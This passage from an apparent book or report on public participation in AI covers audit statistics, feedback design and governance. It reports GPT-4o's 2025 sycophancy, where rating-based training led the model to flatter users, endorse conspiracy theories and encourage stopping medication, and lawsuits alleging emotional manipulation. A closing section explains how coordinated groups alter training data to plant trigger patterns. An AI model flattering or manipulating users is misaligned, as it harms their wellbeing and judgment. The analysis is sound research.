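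User-led audits can also answer a narrower question that an organiser chooses. FairFare, a tool that collects pay records from ride-hailing drivers, helped drivers organise and contributed to legislation. Before its study of YouTube's buttons, Mozilla asked volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm in response to the audit, so the audit met the first two of Dai and colleagues' conditions more clearly than the third.

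### Whether forty reports are too many

Suppose a city uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. Spanish speakers make up 10% of its users, and they file 40 of the first 200 reports of wrong answers. If they got wrong answers as often as everyone else and were equally likely to report them, the city would expect about 20 reports from them.

Some variation is normal. The standard deviation, which measures its typical size, is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2 reports. The actual number is 20 above the expected number, or about 4.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess this large less than once in 10,000 times.

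But a community group may have encouraged Spanish speakers to report problems, making them twice as likely as others to report the same mistake. Their expected share of the reports is then (10 × 2) ÷ (10 × 2 + 90), or about 18%, which is 36 reports, so 40 is no longer surprising. If the form is available only in English, they may instead be half as likely as others to report a mistake, in which case the chatbot is probably serving them even worse than the raw count suggests.

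| Spanish speakers' likelihood of reporting a mistake | Expected reports out of 200 | How far 40 is above expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely as others | 11 | 9.3 standard deviations |
| Equally likely | 20 | 4.7 standard deviations |
| Twice as likely | 36 | 0.7 standard deviations |

The reports themselves don't reveal which row is right. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what an administrator can conclude by assuming a limit on over-reporting:

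relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and b is the largest factor by which its reports per actual harm could exceed the average. Dividing β by b gives the minimum relative risk. If β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, the group experiences harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. For the Spanish speakers, β is 2. If they report harm twice as readily as everyone else, b is about 1.8, and their estimated risk is 1.1 times the average.

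### Checking the reports every day

An administrator who wants to catch problems early will keep checking as reports arrive, and every check is another chance for a false alarm. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm at one check has a risk of about 14% over five evenly spaced checks. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the risk of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. One of their tests counts the group's reports, N, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit that grows with the total number of reports, t:

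N ≥ tβp + C√(2.07t × ln(m(2 + log₂t)² ÷ α))

Here p is the group's share of users, m is the number of groups the administrator is watching, and α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The administrator sets β to the amount of over-representation that should not count as a problem. C can take two values. The larger, ½, gives an exact guarantee, while the smaller raises alarms sooner but gives only an approximate guarantee that depends on having many reports.

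Suppose the city watches only Spanish speakers, accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm and sets β to 1. After 200 reports in total, the limit for Spanish speakers is about 36 with the smaller C and about 47 with the larger, so 40 reports from them would raise an alarm only with the smaller C. A city that planned to check only once would need 26 to raise an alarm. If the city sets β to 1.8, to allow for Spanish speakers reporting twice as readily, 40 reports don't raise an alarm with either C.

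The other test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets that each new report will come from a Spanish speaker. At the highest stake, the gambler gains 90% when it does and loses 10% when it doesn't, which is a fair bet if Spanish speakers file 10% of the reports. If the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching €10 is at most 10%. The city can therefore raise an alarm at €10 and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, no matter how often it checks. The actual test adjusts the stakes as it goes, but with 40 of 200 reports from Spanish speakers, a gambler who always bet the highest stake would end up with about €6,700.

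Dai and colleagues tried the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They processed the reports in the order they arrived and compared 29 groups by age and sex, looking for any with more than twice its expected share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were at greatest risk.

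The result shows that a few dozen reports can be enough when one group is affected much more than others. But the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine. A chatbot's administrator would first have to notice that many differently worded complaints describe the same problem.

### How ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic

In April 2025, user feedback contributed to a fault in ChatGPT and helped expose it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with several reward signals, including whether its answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them.

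For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report training a comparison model without the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

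OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

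The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT encouraging people to stop taking their medication and endorsing conspiracy theories. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from its usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked the people who had spoken up.

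OpenAI's accounts don't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring. Dai and colleagues suspect that the complaints mattered because likes and reposts on Twitter crudely aggregated them, making it obvious that many people had noticed the same thing. Sycophancy also suited social media because it affected all kinds of users and a screenshot of it could be funny or shocking.

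Less obvious problems can last longer. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night (2025)*, an analysis of Reddit discussions about mental health from the same month, found that users were already concerned about overly agreeable answers. Other Reddit users described partners or relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. The April update could not explain all of these cases, and restoring an earlier model would not have fixed them.

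OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, to test for sycophancy beforehand and to announce even small updates. It also planned a testing phase in which volunteers could try a model early and comment on it.

### Feedback as a target and feedback as evidence

Developers can make thumbs-up ratings part of the score a model is trained to increase, which pushes the model towards whatever earns more of them. Alternatively, they can treat the ratings as evidence and give them to someone who can ask why users gave them before deciding what to change.

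Suppose someone in debt asks a chatbot whether to leave their job and sell candles, and gives its enthusiastic yes a thumbs-up. A reward signal would count the answer as a success, even though a person reading the conversation might notice that it ignored the debt. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April case describes the general danger that a model learns to exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers without improving the answers.

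Recent experiments suggest that this danger extends beyond a few careless users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to take their side. The sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

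This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The plan would work if people tired of flattery or came to regret it. But if they keep enjoying it and coming back, measures of satisfaction and continued use will reward sycophancy too. A developer would need to measure what happens to people afterwards, such as whether they made up with the friend they argued with.

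Feedback can also mislead a company that uses it as evidence. OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic model, and the company gave their approval too much weight. But a company can reconsider evidence when it gets new information, as OpenAI did that weekend. Once it has used ratings to train a model, correcting the mistake means retraining the model or going back to an earlier version.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

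On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained because they wanted the old model back. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Only paying users regained access.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative writing to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Others felt the loss more personally. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, Syracuse University researcher Huiqian Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the removal. Over 33% described the model as more than a tool, and 22% as a companion. *Large Language Lovers (2026)* found a sharp rise in posts about model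 changes among Reddit users with AI companions.

The reprieve lasted six months. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional or sensitive messages with a different model, even though they had selected GPT-4o. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese news article on the campaign to save the model, reports that OpenAI described this as a safety measure and continued it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

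Campaigners disputed what that figure meant, pointing out that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching subscribers to newer models, so they had to change back by hand. The figure therefore counted the people who selected the model, not everyone who wanted it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI went ahead anyway. About 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters two weeks later, and by October a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that others could run it. ITHome reports that OpenAI has not replied. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports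 that this access ends in January 2027.

The protest had effects beyond the six months. OpenAI says the protest shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls over ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. These effects may not last, since OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The right conclusion for OpenAI to draw from the complaints is less clear. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. The qualities that some users begged OpenAI to preserve may have harmed others. Counting complaints can show that both groups exist, but someone still has to weigh one group's loss of a companion against the risk of harm to the other.

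### An earlier warning on Reddit

OpenAI might have been better prepared for the reaction if it had monitored what people were writing about ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about the product, covering December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to identify recurring themes without a preset list of topics, then tracked how common each theme was.

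Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In the week after GPT-5's launch, 1,332 posts complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional tie. OpenAI estimated that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. A company that looked only at how often people used ChatGPT this way could easily have underestimated how much this use mattered to them.

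The researchers then used sequential tests to simulate monitoring the forum in real time. The first alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. After that update, OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The simulation had advantages a real monitor would lack. The researchers chose to follow the therapy theme because they knew it had become important. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert around the same time, and nobody would have known whether that mattered. When the software used only the themes it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it raised no alert about therapy.

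OpenAI also could not have known from an alert alone how to respond. About 20% of the posts about therapy described a positive effect on the writer's life, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The growing number of therapy posts was a reason to study these users, but it did not show whether ChatGPT was helping or harming them.

### What feedback buttons miss

Companies can also ask users for reports directly, and most popular AI products have a button for this. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and the online marketplace eBay, studied how well these buttons work. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, found that eight had no way to give feedback, and compared the other 32. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each reviewed the feedback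 tools of three products. Finally, 13 eBay customers imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and tried a new feedback design.

In some products, feedback buttons were hard to find because they appeared only when a user moved the mouse over an answer or held a finger on it. Some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile app.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons worked well for unhelpful answers. When customers imagined a more serious problem, some ignored the buttons, which they saw as a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report it. Products that listed types of problem always included poor quality, such as inaccuracy or the wrong tone, but only sometimes included harm, bias or offensive content. A company that counts reports by category could therefore conclude that harm is rare only because its form has no category for it.

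Customers also disagreed about what they were rating. When an answer combined text with a list of products, some thought a thumbs-down applied to the list, while others thought it applied to the text or the whole feature. If developers use such ratings to train a model, they may penalize good text because it appeared above a bad recommendation.

Some customers doubted that anyone would read their feedback. They thought a company was more likely to use it if the form offered both a list of problems and a space for comments, because the list would send the report to the right team and the comment would explain the problem. Designers can use this advice, but the study only measured opinions about a prototype. It did not test whether a better form leads to more reports, or whether a company that receives more reports fixes more problems.

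### Who reports and who stays silent

Unlike a recruited survey panel, a reporting system collects feedback only from people who decide to use it. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) compares several groups whose feedback might represent the public's. Records of users' conversations show what people do with AI, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards. Study participants can answer those questions, but they typically earn no more than $10 an hour, which may affect who signs up.

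Reddit's users are younger, whiter, better educated and more often male than the general population. Around half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT came from people who had not posted there before, so a few enthusiasts did not dominate the discussion. But the study couldn't include anyone who was unhappy with ChatGPT but told nobody, or who simply stopped using it.

People may stay silent because they don't know they can report a problem, or because the form takes too long. Others don't realise anything is wrong. A user has little reason to complain when a chatbot has just told them they were right about a quarrel, and someone with a delusion may be grateful to the chatbot that encourages it. Relatives may notice the problem first, which is a good reason to let people report on behalf of someone else.

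Small groups have a further disadvantage in Dai and colleagues' sequential tests. If a system harms two groups equally, the tests will tend to detect the problem in the larger group first, because its reports accumulate faster. The tests also require the administrator to know each group's share of users. An outside organisation would struggle to estimate what share of ChatGPT users are blind, for example, and OpenAI may not know either.

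People could flood an AI system with false reports, just as they sometimes flood websites with bad reviews to punish a business. Honest reports can also be mistaken. For example, a rejected loan applicant may suspect discrimination when the bank had a good reason to refuse.

Dai and colleagues used records of real mortgage applications made to three large American lenders in 2019 to test the effect of mistaken reports. They simulated complaints from rejected applicants and used them to search for groups in which lenders often refused people whose debts were low relative to their income. In one simulation, these financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain. In another, they were the least likely, so many more complaints came from people with heavy debts.

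When the betting test was set to flag groups with at least 1.2 times their expected share of complaints, the misleading complaints did little harm. The test raised an alarm after an average of 638 complaints when healthy applicants complained most, and after 403 when they complained least. The first group it flagged had 1.70 times the average rate of refusals that looked unjustified in the first case, and 1.65 times in the second.

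The quicker counting test was less reliable. In one setting with misleading complaints, it raised an alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it identified had only 1.05 times the average rate. An administrator who acted on such an alarm could accuse a bank of discriminating against people it had treated almost the same as everyone else.

Administrators can reduce such mistakes by investigating a random sample of reports to see how many are accurate. They can also ask a random sample of people who filed no report whether they had a problem. For the benefits chatbot, a few hundred such interviews could show whether Spanish speakers report more readily than others or receive more wrong answers.

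## How much authority participants have

A city that collects reports about its benefits chatbot may learn that Spanish speakers get more wrong answers, but the people who filed the reports can't make the city fix the problem. OpenAI's survey participants were in a similar position because the company's staff decided what to change in the Model Spec.

### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), by the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein, ranks ways of involving residents in city planning by how much power residents gain. At the bottom, officials use meetings to manipulate residents or treat their complaints as personal failings. In the middle, officials inform residents, ask for their opinions or give a few of them seats on a committee that can outvote them. Residents make decisions, alone or with officials, only near the top.

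Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, interviewed people about participation in the AI industry and sorted the methods they mentioned into Arnstein's three broad groups:

| Arnstein's group | Her rungs, from the top down | Some methods from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Cooperatives, citizens' juries, participatory design |
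| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | Workshops, user testing, crowdsourcing |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Surveys, requests for comment |

However, a method's name is a poor guide to its place on the ladder. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear evidence and make a recommendation. If a company can ignore that recommendation, the jurors have no more power than people who answer a survey. Surveys can also lead to changes, as when OpenAI revised some of its wording after one.

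Delgado and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking four questions about each project: why it needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part, and how. On each question, a project may consult stakeholders, include them in discussing set options, collaborate with them on new options, or let them own the process. A city that asked residents to rate its chatbot's tone would be consulting them. If residents decided whether to have a chatbot at all, and how to reach that decision, they would own the process. Delgado and colleagues want to describe how much say people have, which can vary across the four questions within a single project. They don't think every project should let stakeholders own the process.

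### What projects let people decide

Delgado and colleagues applied these questions to 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods.

| What stakeholders could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help set the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model, such as its features or objective | 8 |
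| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |
| Discuss early on how they would take part | 0 |

Participants could influence a system's appearance or its explanations much more often than its purpose. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose who took part, often by approaching people they could easily reach.

The count of zero for ruling out AI may partly reflect how the projects were chosen. Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, so if residents had persuaded a team to drop the AI, the project would probably not have been among the 80. The search method is a less likely explanation for why so few projects let people influence the model.

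Twelve researchers and practitioners who had worked on participatory AI projects explained why they had settled for less participation than they wanted. Company leaders set the targets, and academics had to publish quickly or fit the work into a semester. In child welfare, the law kept children from having any say in decisions about them. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought two hours was better than nothing.

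Some teams saved time by using proxies for stakeholders. The food charity in Pittsburgh had staff at pantries and shelters speak for the clients, and it used software models of the participants to vote on each donation. Proxies make frequent decisions practical, but the people they represent may never learn of a proxy's mistakes.

A more recent survey, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), is more encouraging. It catalogued 131 initiatives, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian work. The most common kinds were community-led projects (39), joint design (26) and participation in governance (22), while only six were public consultations. People helped define the problem in 85 initiatives and took part in governance in 72.

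Mushkani included an initiative in the catalogue only if public documents described a way for stakeholders to influence decisions. The catalogue therefore can't show what share of participatory projects give people such influence, and a documented procedure doesn't prove that anyone's input changed a decision. The catalogue is also skewed towards places that publish a lot in English. The United States, Britain, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the entries. Mushkani gave 25 entries the lowest of three grades for evidence.

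The two surveys chose projects differently, but both show that participants seldom work on the model itself. Of the 131 initiatives in Mushkani's survey, only 16 involved participants in training a model and nine in developing one. This may be partly because training takes technical skill, but choosing what a model should optimise is a value judgment that people without that skill can make.

### Inside commercial laboratories

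Companies build most of the widely used models, yet neither survey covers those companies in much detail. Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The interviewees mostly thought well of participation but struggled to get their companies to pay for it. Some had to present a project about bias or fairness as a way to increase revenue. No one was clearly responsible for the work, few staff had the skills for it, and those who took it on could expect little reward. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another suggested that publishing the methods might give away intellectual property.

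Most interviewees couldn't describe in any detail what their own company did to involve participants. Groves and colleagues took this as a sign that companies were doing very little, because they had chosen many of the interviewees for their interest in participation. They concluded that the participation that did happen gave participants no decision-making power.

That was nearly four years ago, and some of it is out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI have since run large public-input projects and published their methods and data, so fear of giving away secrets no longer stops every company. The conclusion about power has held up better, because both companies still choose what to ask and what to do with the answers.

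### Publicity and unpaid work

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for projects that use participants to make a company look good. In *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues distinguish three things that people call participation. Participation as work includes supplying the data that trains a model, often without consent or pay. Participation as consultation might be a single focus group. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a system. The danger is that a company will use people's work or consult them briefly, then claim to have given them a lasting role in its decisions.

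Some people inside the industry share this worry. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues summed up the attitude as "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."

A little participation may well improve a system, as several of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees would argue. A focus group can find a confusing button or an insulting label, and users benefit even if the company's motives were poor. But this benefit doesn't justify the company using the focus group as evidence that the community approved of the system, since nobody asked the group about that.

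A more direct remedy for unpaid work is to pay people. Under the UbuntuAI proposal, for example, African artists would build a shared collection of their work and license it to AI developers for payment. The project is still exploratory. Payment also doesn't give people a say, as the position of paid raters shows.

### Models that serve everyone

Participatory design began in particular workplaces, but developers of foundation (general-purpose) models want them to be useful for almost anything. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that this breadth puts a "participatory ceiling" on how much power affected people can have over such a model.

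A review of the ways developers had sought outside input included ratings of answers, public votes on principles, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Nearly all of these amounted to consultation or inclusion. In Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, for instance, participants could propose principles but had no say in the model's training data, its permitted uses, or whether it was released.

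Suresh and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that companies have little incentive to share control, especially when the law doesn't hold them liable for what others do with their models. The second is that people know most about their own circumstances, but have to think in generalities when they help shape a universal model. This would be true even if a charity or a government built the model. A teacher may have no useful opinion on whether an AI should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions, but could say a great deal about a tutoring tool for their own classroom.

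As a remedy, they propose letting people take part at more points between the general model and its users. In their building metaphor, the general model is the foundation. Above it is a "subfloor" of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

Suppose clinics want software that listens to appointments and writes up notes. At the subfloor, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, since no single clinic could collect enough. They could then adapt a speech model to the recordings and test it for known problems, such as biased assessments of pain. Patients and staff at each clinic would decide whether to use the tool at all, and individual patients could opt out. In journalism, a union could use the subfloor to press copyright claims on behalf of many writers who could not afford to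 sue an AI company alone.

The proposal gives decisions to people with relevant knowledge, but its examples are hypothetical. Someone would have to fund the patient groups for years. The subfloor would also depend on a company that could change or withdraw the model, as happened to people who liked GPT-4o. Some rules have to apply to the foundation, because a ban on helping people build weapons would achieve little if each field could drop it. People who want a say in those rules would still face the same limit on their authority.

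### Participation that ends at launch

Of the 68 projects in Delgado and colleagues' survey that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 did so only once. This is a serious weakness if alignment is a continuing process, because the people who took part will have no role when the system or its use changes.

Projects often run out of money, and participants and researchers then both lose their roles. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees had set up a multi-year project hoping to find outside funding later.

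A permanent institution can avoid this. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Food and Drug Administration recruits patients, relatives and carers into temporary government posts, where they advise its review teams and sit on its advisory committees. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2012, which made it more stable. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested that the AI industry could learn from how the agency involves patients in reviewing medical devices. The patients still only advise, but the programme continues from one product to the next, and the manufacturer doesn't choose who takes part.

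### Public bodies that record objections and carry on

A public body may hold meetings for years, keep careful records of them and change nothing. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, attribute this to the way participation is recorded. Officials account for it with attendance figures, summaries of feedback and compliance reports, and they usually settle on these categories before anyone has spoken. A complaint about data security fits the categories easily, but a demand to abandon the system tends to be left out or recorded as something milder. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and illustrate it with 22 documents from three American cases.

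In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software that scores families when someone calls its child welfare hotline. The county called community engagement a priority and mentioned six meetings about the project. But an evaluation shows that the stakeholders the county consulted were agency staff, service providers, advocates, foundations and a judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document showing that families with records in the system took part. In separate research, affected families had objected that the software treats poverty as a sign of risk. The official documents discuss whether the software's predictions are accurate, but they contain no record of the county considering that objection.

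The Detroit police began using face recognition in 2017 under a contract the city council had not approved. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member answered that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool, and the council extended the contract. In 2021 the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. The ordinance exempts emergencies, and Petty pointed out that the police would decide what counts as an emergency.

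Oakland, California, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the law established the power to refuse before any particular dispute began, the commission is independent of the police, the agency that wants the technology has to justify it, and that agency must report every year. Residents won these rules by organising against an earlier surveillance centre.

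Even in Oakland, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the documents. The elected council also holds the power to refuse, and it has to consider the commission's advice but doesn't have to follow it.

Three cases from one country are a narrow basis for a claim about institutions in general. Pandey and Saxena reply that they chose the cases because they differ. They add that their claim would be false if even one participatory project had given a community real control over a public AI system without any outside legal authority. They found no such project in the research they reviewed.

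Their evidence from Detroit has a further weakness. Their source for the council's debate is a report by WDET, a local radio station, and a journalist may leave out part of a discussion for reasons unrelated to official categories. The vote also doesn't show that the council ignored Petty's objection, since the council may have understood it and disagreed. The Allegheny documents are stronger evidence, because the county and its evaluators produced them and could have included the families' objection.

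Better records could help a little. Pandey and Saxena want agencies to publish dissent, including every demand not to deploy a system, and to treat a failure to respond as something they must correct. But they put more weight on giving people legal authority before a consultation begins, because an agency can record an objection accurately and still dismiss it.

### Contracts and employment law

Workers can get such authority through a union. Pandey and Saxena note that in the Scandinavian Utopia project, a legal agreement with trade union backing supported the workers' part in design. If the employer ignored them, they could turn to the agreement and the union.

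American screenwriters used the same kind of power in 2023. After striking for almost five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars film and television studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

These terms bind the studios, and a writer can enforce them with the guild's help, whereas no survey binds OpenAI. However, they govern how employers use AI, not how developers train or adjust models. The contract also didn't resolve the disagreement between the guild and the studios about using scripts as training data. It ran only until 1 May 2026, so the guild had to negotiate again. A union keeps such protections only while it is strong enough to renew them, and most people affected by AI have no union.

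Laws can protect people who would struggle to win such a contract. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Software often assigns their jobs, affects their pay and suspends their accounts.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and if the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Platforms must also assess the effects of their automated systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the assessment.

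Before a platform introduces such a system or substantially changes one, it must inform and consult the workers' representatives. They may bring in their own expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay reasonable costs for that expert. This addresses a common weakness of participation, that only the company's side understands the software. On Arnstein's ladder, though, consultation is still tokenism. The representatives can delay or expose a bad change, but the directive doesn't let them veto it. The directive's firmest protections, such as the rule that a person must decide on suspensions, don't depend on consultation.

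### A citizens' council with federal contracts behind it

Chatbot users have no employer to bargain with, but governments are large customers of AI companies and can set conditions on their purchases. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (June 2026) proposed using this buying power to give the American public a say in behaviour specifications.

A council of 100 randomly selected people, representative of the country, would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of them. AI companies, research organisations and universities could submit candidate constitutions, as could members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would analyse the submissions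 and later check how the resulting models behaved. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, the centre could reconvene the council to amend it.

No company would have to take part, but Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, expects few to give up the income. He also expects businesses and charities to come to prefer models that meet the same standard. He thinks Congress is too slow and too widely distrusted to do the job. He cites two failures at Meta as well. Too few users voted when the company put some of its policies to a ballot, and its Oversight Board has no direct connection to users.

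The council would have financial leverage that participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects lacked, because a company that disregarded the council's choice would lose money. Its members would also have months to learn about the subject, rather than the minutes a survey allows.

But the council members would choose among texts written by others, mostly organisations with the time and expertise. If every submission neglected the same problem, the council could do little about it at that stage. Selecting members at random wouldn't prevent this, and the federal centre's training and analysis could influence them further. The government would also have to test the models, since they don't always follow their specifications. People in other countries who use the same models would have no seat on the council.

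A month later, *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) described a way to test models directly. Each randomly selected panel would work through hypothetical cases in one area of government, such as policing, and explain its decisions. Models would get the same cases, and officials would give a significant preference to the models whose conclusions and reasons came closest to the panel's. A separate commission would keep the cases secret until the test so that companies couldn't train for them.

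Frazier and Reddie raise several objections to their own proposal. A model scores higher for resembling the public even where the public is mistaken, so companies might produce a political form of sycophancy. The public has no single view on abortion or guns, so for such issues Frazier and Reddie would test whether a model represents each side fairly. On technical subjects such as bank regulation, panel members would depend on what experts told them. Frazier and Reddie also want officials to be free to choose a model that differs from the public if they have a good reason. This makes the scheme safer than a binding vote, but the panels would mostly be advisory.

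### Influence through shared data

People who supply a system's training data may be able to change its behaviour without permission from the company or the government. One person's records have almost no effect on a model trained on millions. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much effect a coordinated group can have.

In their main example, the members of a group alter their own data so that a model learns to connect a particular pattern with a result the group wants. The group succeeds to the extent that the finished model gives that result when it meets the pattern. If the model learns as well as possible from its data, then:

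success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the pattern. Δ (delta) measures how strongly the ordinary data favours a different result, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The group is in effect competing with existing records that contain the same pattern, so a small group can outweigh those records if they are few or do not clearly favour any one result.

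The table gives the minimum success that the formula guarantees when Δ is 0.5:

| Group's share of the data | Pattern in 0.1% of ordinary data | Pattern in 1% of ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | No guarantee |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 95% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 99% | 90.5% |

Once a group is large enough, extra members raise the guarantee only slightly. With the rarer pattern, the guarantee rises by 40 percentage points when the group grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of the data, but by only four when it grows from 1% to 5%.

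Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model that labels each CV with up to ten technical skills. They trained the model more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. When members could change both their CVs and the labels the model learned from, a group succeeded almost every time with a fraction of a percent of the data, or fewer than 100 CVs. When members could change only their CVs, a group needed a few hundred. As the theory predicts, groups needed fewer members when the rest of the data was less informative.

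The researchers controlled the training data and could make every member follow the plan, but real groups are less orderly. In experiments for *Sync or Sink* (2025), poor coordination cut a group's success from 100% to just under 60% in some cases, and a group did worse than one half its size when it had four times as much disorder. Several groups with different aims may also act at once. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives formulas that let each group estimate its chances of success when it knows only part of what the others are doing.

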